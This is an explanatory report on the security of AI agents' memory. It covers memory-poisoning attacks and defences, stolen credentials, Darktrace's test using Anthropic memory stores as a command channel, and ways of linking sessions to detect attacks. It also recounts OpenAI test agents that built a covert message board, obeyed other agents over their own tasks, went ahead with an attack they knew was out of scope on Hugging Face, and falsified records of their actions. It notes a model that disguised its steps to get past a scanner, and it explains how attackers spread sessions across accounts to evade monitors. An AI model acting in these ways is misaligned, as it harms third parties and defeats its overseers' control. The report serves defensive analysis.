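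Condensing an agent's memory can filter out attacks. Yang and colleagues found that attacks succeeded about 77% of the time when the agent kept its raw history, about 12% when it saved reflections on its work, and 3–15% when it saved refined lessons. Condensing often removed the hostile text, but it also removed other detail that an agent on a long job might need. The attacks that survived were more dangerous, because the agent could now hold them as general rules.

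*Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection* (Leong, 2026) examines the order of an agent's actions instead of the text. In one type of system, an attack could succeed only if the agent fetched a fact from memory before sending an email, a sequence that was rare in other sessions. This method works only if fetching a memory is a visible step. A file that the harness loads at every start would leave no such trace.

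The four rules tested in *Trojan Hippo Bench* have the strongest evidence, because the attacker could adapt to them. For each combination of topic, memory type and defence, a search program tried variants of the hostile email for up to 40 rounds. The first rule saves only what the user typed, the second blocks saving after the agent has read outside content, and the third limits each entry to 80 characters. After untrusted content enters a session, the fourth and strictest rule blocks every tool that can send data out.

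These rules work largely by removing useful functions. Under the strictest one, an assistant that has read an email can't reply to it. Jiang and colleagues measured usefulness on seven groups of harmless tasks and took the harmonic mean of the scores *u*,

*H* = 7 / (1/*u*₁ + 1/*u*₂ + … + 1/*u*₇),

which is zero if the agent fails any group completely. An agent that scores 100% on six groups and 0% on the seventh has an ordinary average of 86% but a harmonic mean of zero. Both the strictest rule and the ban on saving after outside content scored zero with every model and memory type. Saving only the user's own words did better in places, reaching 82% with GPT-5.4 in one set-up, but it scored zero with GLM-5 in the same set-up.

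### PerMIT's confirmation gate

Jiang and colleagues designed PerMIT to let an agent use outside information without trusting it in advance. A separate model with no tools searches the untrusted part of memory. The agent that plans and acts receives only a handle, a placeholder that it can pass around but not read. The content must pass a confirmation gate before the agent can read it or use it in a sensitive action. The gate shows the exact text, its source and the user's original instruction to a person or another model, who accepts or rejects the content. If the agent summarises untrusted content, the summary stays untrusted, which addresses the laundering problem.

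Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems about this design and checked the core for a single user with Lean 4, software that verifies mathematical proofs. According to the first theorem, every value that reaches a sensitive tool is either exactly what the user typed or a value that someone accepted at the gate for that tool. The second compares two runs, *ρ*₁ and *ρ*₂, with the same user inputs, starting state and random choices but different untrusted content. If *DT* is everything the gate displayed and decided, and *Beh* is everything the agent did, then

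*DT*(*ρ*₁) = *DT*(*ρ*₂) ⇒ *Beh*(*ρ*₁) = *Beh*(*ρ*₂).

An attacker can therefore influence the agent only by getting content past the gate, where it leaves a record.

The theorems don't show that decisions at the gate are correct. Someone could accept the false claim about the contractor because it sounds plausible. Acceptance also covers later uses of the same value with the same tool, whatever the purpose. If a user approves the contractor's address for sending a maintenance schedule, the agent could later send a list of passwords there without asking again.

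In the experiments, none of the Trojan Hippo attacks succeeded when a language model controlled the gate. This held for all seven agent models, whether the verifier was the agent's own model or either of two small Qwen models. Even when the gate accepted everything, only 10% of attacks succeeded with two of the four models tested this way, and none with the other two. The separation behind the gate therefore seems to provide much of the protection.

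The zeros need some caution. The comparison defences had 20 cases in each set-up. If PerMIT had the same number, zero successes would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%, since 0.86^20 is roughly 5%. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 also resisted every attack without any defence, so PerMIT could not improve on their results. Yet MemGhost, which uses a different kind of attack, succeeded against Sonnet 4.6 in 71.4% of background runs. PerMIT's experiments don't include MemGhost, whose plausible false facts would be harder for the gate to catch than an order to send private data to a stranger.

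Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't let an attacker search for text that would fool the live verifiers. They also didn't measure how long people would take to review requests. On the four main models, automatic review wrongly rejected 9–14% of harmless requests when the verifier was the agent's own model, and 8–32% when it was one of the small ones. With Kimi K2.5 as the agent, one small verifier cut the harmonic mean from 90% to 50%.

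A simpler defence, in which a model audits each retrieved entry, sometimes did as well. With GPT-5.4 and a searchable database, it also stopped every attack, and the agent's harmonic mean was 91%, compared with 79% for PerMIT with self-verification. But with GLM-5 the auditor let through 5% of attacks, and it offers no guarantee for text it wrongly accepts. PerMIT's guarantee may be worth the lost convenience for an agent that can send money or change servers.

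A security guarantee also depends on whether the code implements it correctly. Das and colleagues reported no successful attacks against their strictest rule, which they describe as provably secure. When Jiang and colleagues ran the supplied code with GLM-5, two of 20 attacks succeeded for each of two memory types. They found that an email search marked the session as untrusted in one part of the program but not in the part that blocked outgoing mail. The logs don't show whether the planted memories caused these leaks, but the rule should have stopped them either way.

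PerMIT also has a version for memory that many users share. Once enough users (ten in the experiments) have accepted an entry for a particular tool, others can use the entry without a new check. Jiang and colleagues calculate that each attempt to plant a false entry has at most a 0.896% chance of getting it to that point, assuming that honest reviewers catch a false entry at least 60% of the time. At that maximum rate, an attacker who could make 100 independent attempts would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once.

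In a live test, none of 12 hostile entries gained the status. In the simulations, the risk rose when reviewers made the same mistakes, so Jiang and colleagues recommend reviewers from different models and users. However, each community in their live test used a single model family to explore the tasks, check the knowledge and review the shared entries, so ten approvals from such a community may provide much less protection than ten independent ones.

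## Stored credentials and memory held by the model provider

An attacker who plants a false entry in an agent's memory needs the agent to act on it, but one who reads a password stored there can log in without the agent.

### Remembering a key or asking for access

Suppose the agent that patches 400 servers uses one maintenance account. It could save the account's password in its notes. Or it could note only which account to use, and a separate program could check each request and log in for the agent without revealing the password.

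Anyone who copies the first set of notes can log in to all 400 servers from another computer until somebody changes the password. The agent's logs won't show these logins, because the agent didn't make them. The second set of notes gives a thief no way to log in.

Anthropic's vaults follow the second approach. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, the service replaces a placeholder with the real key as a request leaves the agent's environment, and only if the request is going to a domain the customer approved. When the customer changes the key, running sessions use the new one on their next call, so nobody has to find and correct old notes.

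A vault protects a key from being copied, but an attacker who controls the running agent can still use the key to send requests to the approved domains. The attacker can do this only while controlling the agent, and the program that supplies the key can log each request.

In 2026, an attacker stole an API key from METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, by getting an agent to reveal it. An API key is a string of characters that a program sends with its requests to identify the customer's account. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that the key was held in a researcher's online application, whose login check failed. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of model credits, which the model's developer had given METR free of charge. If the agent had held only a placeholder for the key, the attacker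 might have misused it but couldn't have taken the key.

The average loss was about $28,600 a day. AWS documents short-term keys for Claude that last 12 hours by default. At the same rate of spending, a stolen 12-hour key would have cost at most about $14,300, although the attacker could have spent faster. The attacker had also left a way back into METR's machine. If that machine could issue new keys, the attacker could have collected another when the first expired.

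### The Hermes file permissions

Before version 0.16.0, Hermes, the harness used in the Taiwan and Thailand intrusions, created two files that every user account on the same machine could read. According to VulnCheck's *Hermes Agent < 0.16.0*, these files exposed conversation history, prompts, the data that passed through the agent's tools, and secrets for verifying messages. The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-53870 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. OSV's *CVE-2026-53870* (2026) dates its publication to 17 June and lists 15 affected releases, with version names dated from 12 March to 29 May.

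VulnCheck rates the flaw as medium severity, 6.8 out of 10. An attacker needs access to the machine first, so the flaw matters little on a laptop with one user. On a shared server, the files were open to every colleague with an account and to any program running under its own account, such as a web server an intruder had taken over.

The verification secrets could do more damage than the chat history. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-50519 · Nousresearch · Hermes-Agent* (2026) explains that they confirm a message's integrity and authenticity. The sender of a message *m* attaches a tag

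*t* = HMAC(*k*, *m*),

where HMAC is a standard function and *k* is a secret that both sides hold. The receiver calculates the tag again and accepts the message if the two match. Anyone who has read *k* can produce a valid tag for a message of their own. A flaw that only lets an attacker read files could therefore also let them send the agent false messages, some of which it might save. The advisories don't describe such an attack, and VulnCheck's score assumes no effect on the integrity of data. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-53870* (2026) lists the flaw's exploitation status as proof of concept, which is a demonstration rather than known use by attackers.

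Version 0.16.0 fixes the flaw. It can't undo an earlier leak, so an owner who suspects one still has to replace the secrets.

### Darktrace's laboratory test

In November 2026, Darktrace, a British security company, showed how an attacker could misuse memory that a model's provider hosts. Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* describes the test, which used Anthropic's memory stores. These are collections of text files that Anthropic keeps on its servers so that customers' agents can carry information between sessions.

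In the scenario, an attacker had already compromised a developer's machine and found the user's Claude credentials on it. The researchers wrote tasks in plain English to a memory store. Claude Code, running on the compromised machine, read the tasks, carried them out and saved the results for the researchers to read. New runs of the agent got their tasks from the same store, so the operation didn't depend on any single session.

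The researchers needed nine tasks to have the agent map the local systems on a simulated company network, find a password and the account it belonged to, and copy out a 1 GB file through Anthropic's file service. After setup, all tasks and results passed through the address that Claude Code normally uses to reach the model.

The method did not rely on a vulnerability in Anthropic's platform, and Darktrace had not seen it in real attacks. Tim Bazalgette, Darktrace's Chief AI Officer, told Help Net Security that the company had tested one platform and not reproduced the result elsewhere. He said memory stores are specific to Claude, but OpenAI has an equivalent of the file service.

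Darktrace shared its findings with Anthropic before publication, which Bazalgette called a courtesy because there was no vulnerability to disclose. Help Net Security quotes no response from Anthropic. The company's guide, *Using agent memory*, warns of a related danger, that hostile content an agent reads can poison its memory. Anthropic recommends giving agents read-only access to stores they don't need to change. That probably wouldn't have stopped Darktrace's operator, who could write to the store directly with a valid key.

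The test shows that the method can work, but not how often security teams would miss it. Darktrace also sells detection based on unusual behaviour, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that only unusual behaviour reveals such an attack. But the method uses features that Anthropic documents, so the result is easy to believe.

Stolen AI keys are not rare. iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* reported that keys for AI providers were the largest category of credentials in the Bissa scanner case. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026) describes a criminal seller whose hacking tool runs on stolen keys, so the keys' owners pay for the attacks. These thieves want free use of a model, but in Darktrace's scenario the same kind of key also gives the attacker a place to leave instructions and a route for taking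 data out.

| | Hermes flaw | Darktrace test |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the memory | The user's machine | Anthropic's servers |
| What the attacker needs first | An account on that machine | A compromised machine and Claude credentials |
| What the attacker gains | Sight of history and secrets | A channel for tasks, results and files |
| Cause | Wrong file permissions | Legitimate features and a key that reached them |
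| Remedy | Update to version 0.16.0 | No patch; depends on keys and monitoring |

The Hermes flaw was a programming mistake, and one update removed it. Anthropic can't fix the Darktrace method in the same way, because a customer's own agent has to be able to read and write the store.

### Traffic to a trusted address

A company's firewall can usually detect the destination, volume and timing of encrypted traffic, but not its contents. A connection to an unknown server might raise an alarm, but a coding agent contacts its provider all day. Blocking the provider's address would also disable the agent.

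Ordinary use also uploads a lot of data, because the harness resends earlier text at every step. If a developer's agent has 150,000 tokens in its context window, at about four bytes each, it uploads 0.6 MB per step, or 120 MB over a day of 200 steps. A stolen 10 MB file would add about 8% to the day's total, well within normal variation. Darktrace's 1 GB file would equal more than eight days of uploads, so it should stand out if someone measures each machine separately. In the combined traffic of 20 such developers, about 2.4 GB a day, the same file would add 42%, which could be mistaken for a busy day.

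METR found the thief's use hard to distinguish from its own evaluations because its researchers routinely generated so much model traffic. The thief was calling a model rather than using hosted memory, but the traffic likewise went to a provider that METR used legitimately.

Darktrace recommends comparing an agent's traffic with the programs it starts, and checking both against its usual behaviour. An unusual ratio of uploads to downloads is one possible warning sign.

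The provider is in a better position than the firewall because it receives the text itself. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes a campaign in which agents stole AI keys to pay for their own use of models. Some agents sent requests to decoy model services that Amazon had built. The requests contained the agents' operating memory, including records of their campaigns, and let Amazon's investigators see how the attackers ran the operation.

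### What a stolen key can reach

Bazalgette thinks the main factor is whether a provider offers text storage through the same interface as the model. If it does, the damage from a stolen credential depends on which services and data the credential can reach.

A developer who uses only a coding agent needs a credential only to query the model. A thief who stole a credential limited to that could run up a bill but couldn't leave tasks in a memory store. According to Bazalgette, a standard Claude API key also gives access to memory stores, whereas OAuth credentials, which a program receives when a user signs in, do not. Darktrace found that a store can be added to a workspace, a division of a customer's account, even if the organisation doesn't use Managed Agents, so a company can be exposed through a feature it has never used.

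A stolen key can do more damage at companies that use hosted memory. Anthropic lets customers read and edit saved memories directly through its interface, so a thief whose key reaches the patching agent's store could see which servers are still vulnerable or falsely mark them as patched. Those false entries would poison the agent's memory without the thief having to send a hostile email. Keeping development and production in separate workspaces limits the damage if each key works in only one.

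In the campaign that Amazon uncovered, the operators told their agents to grade each stolen credential by whether it worked and what it gave access to. A credential with limited access is therefore less useful to such a group, even before anyone detects the theft.

Bazalgette advises companies to use OAuth or identity federation where they can, and otherwise to keep keys short-lived and narrow in scope. With identity federation, a program proves its identity through a system the company already runs and receives a temporary token. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* says these tokens expire in minutes, but that federation alone is not a complete security solution.

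A short-lived token can still have broad access. Anthropic's *Authentication* states that API keys and federated tokens grant the same access to its endpoints. Until it expires, a stolen token may therefore give an attacker as much access as a stolen key, unless the customer has restricted the account behind it. An attacker who still controls the developer's machine, as in Darktrace's scenario, may also be able to obtain the next token. Expiry helps most when the attacker has copied a credential but no longer has access to the machine.

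### What the customer can see

Some agents need to write to hosted memory even when their scope is well chosen, and their owners need a way to check what was written. Anthropic gives customers two main records for this.

The first is a version history. Every change to a memory creates a new version that nobody can alter, except to remove sensitive content. Anthropic keeps versions for 30 days, and the most recent ones for longer. According to Anthropic's *Memory Versions*, each version identifies the API key, agent session, service account or user that made the change. This is a form of provenance, but a stolen key still has the developer's identifier, so the history doesn't show whether the developer or a thief used it to write an instruction.

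The second record is an activity feed for the whole organisation. Anthropic's *Query the Activity Feed* lists the creation, change and deletion of memories among the recorded events, along with file uploads and downloads. Events appear within about a minute, and Anthropic keeps them for six years. But the feed only includes events that happen after the customer turns on the interface behind it. A company that turned it on after discovering an intrusion would have to rely on whatever remained in the version history.

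The feed also omits what happens between a memory write and a file upload. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* states that prompts and model responses on the Claude Platform are not available this way. An investigator could see that a key was used to change a memory and later to upload a file, but would need the memory's text or logs from the machine to connect the two.

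A network address would help distinguish the real user from a thief. In Darktrace's scenario, the agent's results came from the developer's machine, while the operator presumably wrote the tasks from elsewhere. However, the feed currently shows 0.0.0.0 as the address for every memory event.

The feed could still provide an early warning for a company that doesn't use hosted memory. That company's feed should contain no memory events, so the creation of a single store would be worth investigating even if the traffic looked normal.

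## Agents that shared notes during the Hugging Face incident

Watching for new memory stores works only if agents save notes where the company expects. In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI made a shared store in a service not designed as memory. They used it to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. No human attacker directed the operation.

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI identified its own models as responsible. On 26 August it published a technical report, alongside an outside investigation by two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), drew on a copy of the agents' messages and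 about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and written reasoning.

### How the board began

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known weakness to exploit. To pass, the agent must retrieve a "flag", a string that proves the exploit worked. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in parallel and intended each to work alone. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

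Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one, since (0.93/198) / (0.07/700) ≈ 47.

The agents got around their isolation by leaving text in an internal service that supplied them all with software packages. Some agents also reached the internet. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

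### What later agents took from it

About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger remaining budget. It asked for notes, and the founder posted a compressed file of findings and open projects. The new agent wrote in its reasoning that it could skip one inspection because the founder had already done it. The two agents had arranged for themselves the kind of handover that a harness arranges between sessions.

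The board came to hold all four kinds of content found in persistent action memory.

| Content | On the board | Sign that other agents used it |
|---|---|---|
| Work items | Tasks assigned by coordinating agents | Agents accepted tasks and passed parts of them on |
| Progress | Research notes, test results, working code | The founder's successor skipped a finished inspection |
| Credentials | Leaked Hugging Face logins, then keys from its servers | An agent took a server key from the board and read ten protected rows of data |
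| Standing instructions | Orders to wait, stop or leave a file to its owner | Agents obeyed some and ignored others |

Work on the board also survived crashes. When an agent's container reset, its memory went back to an earlier state, but its messages stayed on the board. Some agents apparently backed up notes there for that reason. One agent found messages it had written but, according to its reasoning, did not remember sending.

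Agents could also answer a request long after it was made. On the morning of 9 July, the founder asked whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials. About 26 hours later, another agent found working credentials exposed on the internet and immediately posted them. Wijk and colleagues count two of these credentials, while OpenAI counts 14. The next day, the same agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server, a second agent posted a working copy of the method, and hundreds of others stopped their own work to join the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part.

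The strongest evidence that saved material outlasted the agents that saved it comes from 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut those agents out. OpenAI reports that agents running on a different internal model found keys and code from the earlier activity that were still readable, and used them to regain administrator access to the package service.

### Orders from other agents

The founder's successor sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of those on the board while it was active. Wijk and colleagues found that nine agents in a random sample of 30 had received work traceable to it. Because the sample was small, the true share could plausibly be from about 15% to 49%, but even the lower figure would mean that one agent's plan reached a large group.

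An agent could put these assignments ahead of its own task. Coordinators recruited agents that were low on budget as volunteers for experiments likely to ruin those agents' own chance of success. One recruit wrote, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective," but later tried to delay. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents through an official tool. This training may explain why the models treated requests from unknown agents as instructions, but the investigators did not test that explanation.

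Agents sometimes used the board to restrain each other as well. One agent asked for consent to email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first complied. But this system was unreliable. An agent with a riskier proposal allowed about 40 seconds for objections, got none and went ahead. Another found no order on the board against using certain credentials outside Hugging Face, and concluded that it was free to see what they gave access to.

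Anyone who could write to the board could post under any name. On 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an action. Some agents then began to sign messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and signed 429 messages, under 1% of the roughly 63,000 messages that weren't files. A valid signature showed that the same agent had written two messages, but not that either message was true or that the agent had any authority. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

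### Why they attacked Hugging Face

Within hours of the board's creation, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They didn't submit these flags because they believed the scorer, the program that grades each attempt, would also read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. They got this idea from the benchmark's published paper. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags.

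Hundreds of agents therefore spent days on a problem that didn't exist. The board helped the mistake persist. The founder told its successor that the scorer was strict, and other agents warned newcomers not to look at their own flags. The belief was hard to correct because an agent stopped running once it submitted, so it couldn't come back to report that it had passed. Some agents left programs behind to report on the scorer after they had stopped, but the investigators found no case in which the correct information reached the board. As with the false entry for server 112, the observation that would have corrected the mistake was missing from the record.

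This belief is central to METR's explanation of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. The investigators conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked and hoped to find its code or records of earlier test runs. They had an AI model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts, so at least 86 had both labels. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or transcripts were for about 30%.

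OpenAI's report gives a simpler explanation: the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online. Fortune (2026) had described the motive similarly in July. METR's version fits the evidence better, since agents that could already produce any flag had little need for solutions. But the two motives overlap, because a transcript of an earlier run could reveal both a solution and how the scorer had treated it. The investigators also had no time to check the labels carefully.

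### Designed and improvised memory

Unlike memory that a developer designs, the board had no harness to manage it and no reliable record of who wrote each entry. Entries entered an agent's context window only if the agent happened to find them and chose to keep reading. OpenAI legally owned the board but had not set it up and did not at first understand its purpose.

According to OpenAI, such boards grew out of private notes. During training, agents sometimes wrote to shared systems "as a form of external memory" or simply to test what they could do. Other agents found the notes, inferred that they were not alone and began to reply. The first request for help dates from 12 May, when an agent asked for a missing file. Any place where one agent can write and another can read may become shared memory, even if it was meant for something else. The agents in July also passed material through outside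 accounts and public datasets.

Memory that agents improvise has the same practical problems as memory designed for them. By the evening of 9 July, a listing of the board's top level had reached 14 MB. At about four bytes per token, that is 3.5 million tokens, which would fill more than three 1-million-token context windows. Agents created mailboxes so that they could read a short list instead of the whole board. The first mailbox never received a message, but another agent independently had the same idea five hours later. Others copied it, and mailboxes eventually held more than 19,000 entries.

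Deleting an improvised store may not stop agents from making another. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the package service after an outage, and this erased an earlier board. Less than three days later, agents had created a new one by a different method. They couldn't have read the old messages, but OpenAI had trained the research model while boards were in use and believes this reinforced the habit. If so, part of what carried over was in the model's weights, and deleting files would not remove it.

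### What the reports leave open

Neither report compares these agents with a similar group that had no board. Wijk and colleagues think the agents reached several milestones that even a long-running agent couldn't have reached alone, which is probably true of the experiments that required volunteers. But the group never found a general way to fool the scorer it imagined, and the investigators can't say how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. They also couldn't rerun the test, because OpenAI had withdrawn the research model.

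The investigators had nearly complete data. They traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them, and linked six more to a probable author. Their interpretation is less certain because most transcripts were too long to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In at least 96 transcripts, agents had falsified the record of some of their own actions. All the cases the investigators found were small tests, but more skilful falsification would have been harder to spot.

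The investigators also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder reported that METR has called for investigations that trace such behaviour to particular training runs and determine whether the developer's remedies address the cause. OpenAI's explanation of the training is based on its own review.

### An accident under unusual conditions

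OpenAI did not intend the attack. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he saw "no malicious intent" by the company, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

The agents had not lost track of their scope, as the hospital's tester might if its notes dropped an exclusion. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did so. A control outside the model might have prevented this attack, but better notes about the scope would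 not have.

The case is weaker evidence about the agents that companies use every day. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that block dangerous cyber work, used a research model it never intended to release, gave some agents far more reasoning time than its products allow, and included unsolvable tasks. In early experiments, OpenAI found that its production harness and instructions could make the model over 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside the task.

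Making each agent less likely to start such an attack protects less when agents share a record, because they can all use what one of them discovers. Suppose the safeguards cut the chance that an agent starts an attack from 50% to 0.5%. Among 1,000 independent agents, the chance that at least one starts an attack is still 1 − 0.995^1000, or about 99%. However, the other agents might refuse to join, and most companies don't run 1,000 agents on the same kind of problem.

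One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot". That seems fair for AI developers, who routinely run large tests with safeguards off. But the incident doesn't show that an ordinary coding agent with a notes file is likely to attack someone else's servers.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI had earlier chances to act. On 27 June, staff responding to an alert linked the activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package service as a message board, but advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several such missed signals. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the agents' messages.

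After linking its agents to the breach on 20 July, OpenAI disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages. It then removed the package service from the research environment and blocked ExploitGym from running. By late August, it was isolating, restricting or replacing the other services that high-risk tests could reach, and requiring those tests to run in separate virtual machines. It was also writing rules for when staff must escalate unauthorised coordination between agents or between test runs, and expanding its monitoring of agents' reasoning and sequences of actions.

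The changes to services reduce the number of places where one agent can leave something for another, but they can't remove them all because agents need some shared tools to do useful work. OpenAI therefore also plans to train its models to resist messages that arrive through unverified channels. This training would have to avoid making agents ignore legitimate messages from the agents they work with. OpenAI's August report gives no results for it.

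## Detecting an operation spread over many sessions

When OpenAI's staff learned of the agents' message board in June 2026, they had the evidence but didn't see what it meant. Anyone trying to detect a long intrusion has the same problem, because the evidence is spread across many requests, sessions and computers, and each piece can have an innocent explanation.

### Why a single request looks harmless

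Many safety controls for AI assistants judge one action at a time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes them as blocking forbidden actions and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. These controls are enough to stop a request to write ransomware, which is harmful on its own, but they don't help much against an attack split into ordinary-looking tasks, like GTG-1002's.

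A provider could still learn something from each request if it added them up. Say that 10 accounts in a million belong to attackers, and that attackers are twice as likely as other users to ask for a login test. One such request raises the odds that an account is malicious from about 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000, and no provider would act on that. But if the account makes 20 different requests, each twice as likely to come from an attacker, the odds double 20 times:

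(1 / 100,000) × 2^20 ≈ 10.5.

Odds of 10.5 to 1 are a probability of about 91%. The true figure would be lower, because the requests aren't independent. Someone with an honest reason to test a login often also has an honest reason to list the files that login gives access to.

The provider isn't the only party that could do this adding up.

| Where to look | What is visible | Who can see it | What stays hidden |
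|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider's records | Requests, replies and tool calls on each account | The provider | Work done with other companies' models or the attacker's own |
| Agent's memory store | Targets, progress, credentials and orders | Whoever runs the store | Whether the targets' owners agreed |
| Network under attack | Scans, logins, new privileges, data leaving | The victim and its suppliers | The plan, and the attacks on other victims |

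### The model provider's records

Providers have a lot of evidence, but they have had trouble deciding which accounts matter. Guru and colleagues extracted 13,873 actions from the records of the 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned and mapped them to MITRE ATT&CK. The median account used 16 techniques. The number of techniques an account used had a correlation of only 0.27 with its risk score, which means it explains about 7% of the variation in the scores.

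The best single sign of a high-risk account was lateral movement, in which an intruder goes from one machine to others inside a network. The 54 accounts that used Claude for this had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Part of this difference may arise because Anthropic's scoring gives lateral movement a high weight. An alarm for lateral movement alone would have missed the other 778 accounts, or 93.5%.

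Guru and colleagues designed their score for incomplete evidence. It adds three components: the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. Security risk formulas usually multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so an account that had built working malware but had no known victim would score zero. Adding the components suits an operation that the provider may see only in part, but it means the score no longer predicts whether an attack would succeed.

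Anthropic now blocks some prohibited requests to its most capable models as they arrive. It is also developing signals for behaviour that ATT&CK doesn't list, such as a model taking a long series of steps without a person or choosing where to go next in a network. Guru and colleagues give no detection or false-alarm rate for any of this. Neither rate can be calculated from their data, which contains only accounts that Anthropic caught and leaves out the attackers it missed and the honest users it wrongly flagged. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33.5% in the first half of the study year to 56.1% in the second, but this rise is hard to interpret for the same reason, and Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to it.

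OpenAI has gone further towards judging actions together, though only for its own staff's use of a model. It gave some staff a model that works alone for long periods, then paused access after the model took unwanted actions. In one case, a scanner blocked the model's attempt to access other systems' private solutions, and the model disguised its next steps to get past the scanner. OpenAI then built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions in a session for signs that the model is bypassing a limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who resumes the work if the alarm was false.

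To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of past situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. It hasn't published the number of situations, the share caught or the false-alarm rate. There must have been some false alarms, since OpenAI says it is still tuning the system to reduce unnecessary interruptions. The replays also varied by chance, because the model doesn't repeat the same unwanted action in every replay.

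One of the low-severity misses is more concerning than that label suggests. After finding that a resource had disappeared, the model began exploring other machines and, for no good reason, tried unsuccessfully to log in to some that belonged to other employees. The same behaviour in an intruder's session would be an attempt at lateral movement, the strongest warning sign in Anthropic's data.

OpenAI's monitor also depends on a user who wants to know what the model is doing. An attacker who received the alert would resume the session, so a monitor aimed at attackers would have to alert the provider. OpenAI describes the monitor as following one session, however long, and doesn't mention comparing sessions. Each of the 1,200 agents on the message board had its own sequence, and much of the important activity took place between agents.

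### Ten attackers in a million accounts

No rates have been published, so this example uses invented numbers to illustrate how accurate a provider's monitor would have to be. Of the same million accounts, 10 are malicious, and the monitor detects 90% of the malicious ones.

| False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | About 1,000 | 0.9% |
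| 0.001% | 9 | About 10 | 47% |

Honest accounts far outnumber attackers, so with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, investigators would open more than 100 files for each attacker they found. At 0.001%, they would open about two.

Session linking might achieve that hundredfold improvement. It means joining separate sessions into one history before judging them. Imagine that each account runs 20 sessions, and that a rather weak check flags 25% of an attacker's sessions and 0.1% of an honest user's. If one flag were enough for an alarm, about 2% of honest accounts, nearly 20,000, would set one off. Now let the provider wait for three flags. If *p* is the chance of a flag in one session, the chance of at least three in 20 is

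1 − (1 − *p*)^20 − 20*p*(1 − *p*)^19 − 190*p*²(1 − *p*)^18.

This comes to about 91% for an attacker and about 0.0001%, or one in a million, for an honest user. In theory, linking does better than the target.

The calculation is only valid if false flags are random, and many aren't. A penetration tester scans networks, tests logins and records weaknesses in session after session. If 1,000 of the million accounts belong to testers, and the check flags their sessions as often as an attacker's, about 909 of them will reach three flags. The provider is then almost back at its original 1,000 false alarms. Linking sessions gets rid of accidental flags, but it can't distinguish an authorized tester from an attacker who does the same work.

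Separating legitimate testers from attackers takes information from outside the sessions, which Anthropic's verification programme for defenders is meant to provide. If 990 of the 1,000 testers had registered and the monitor ignored them, about nine of the other ten would still trigger an alarm. Adding the one accidental case gives about 10 false alarms, the number in the better row of the table. So the improvement looks achievable with linking and verification together, but probably not with linking alone. Verification also makes a registered account more valuable to a thief, and it confirms who the tester is but not that each target's owner agreed to a test.

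### Gaps in the history

Attackers can also avoid building up a history on one account. If the attacker in the example spreads the 20 sessions evenly over two accounts, the chance that either reaches three flags falls from 91% to 72%. With four accounts it is 35%, and with ten it is zero, because each account has only two sessions. A provider can try to link accounts that share a payment card or a network address, but this may also link the accounts of strangers who work in the same office.

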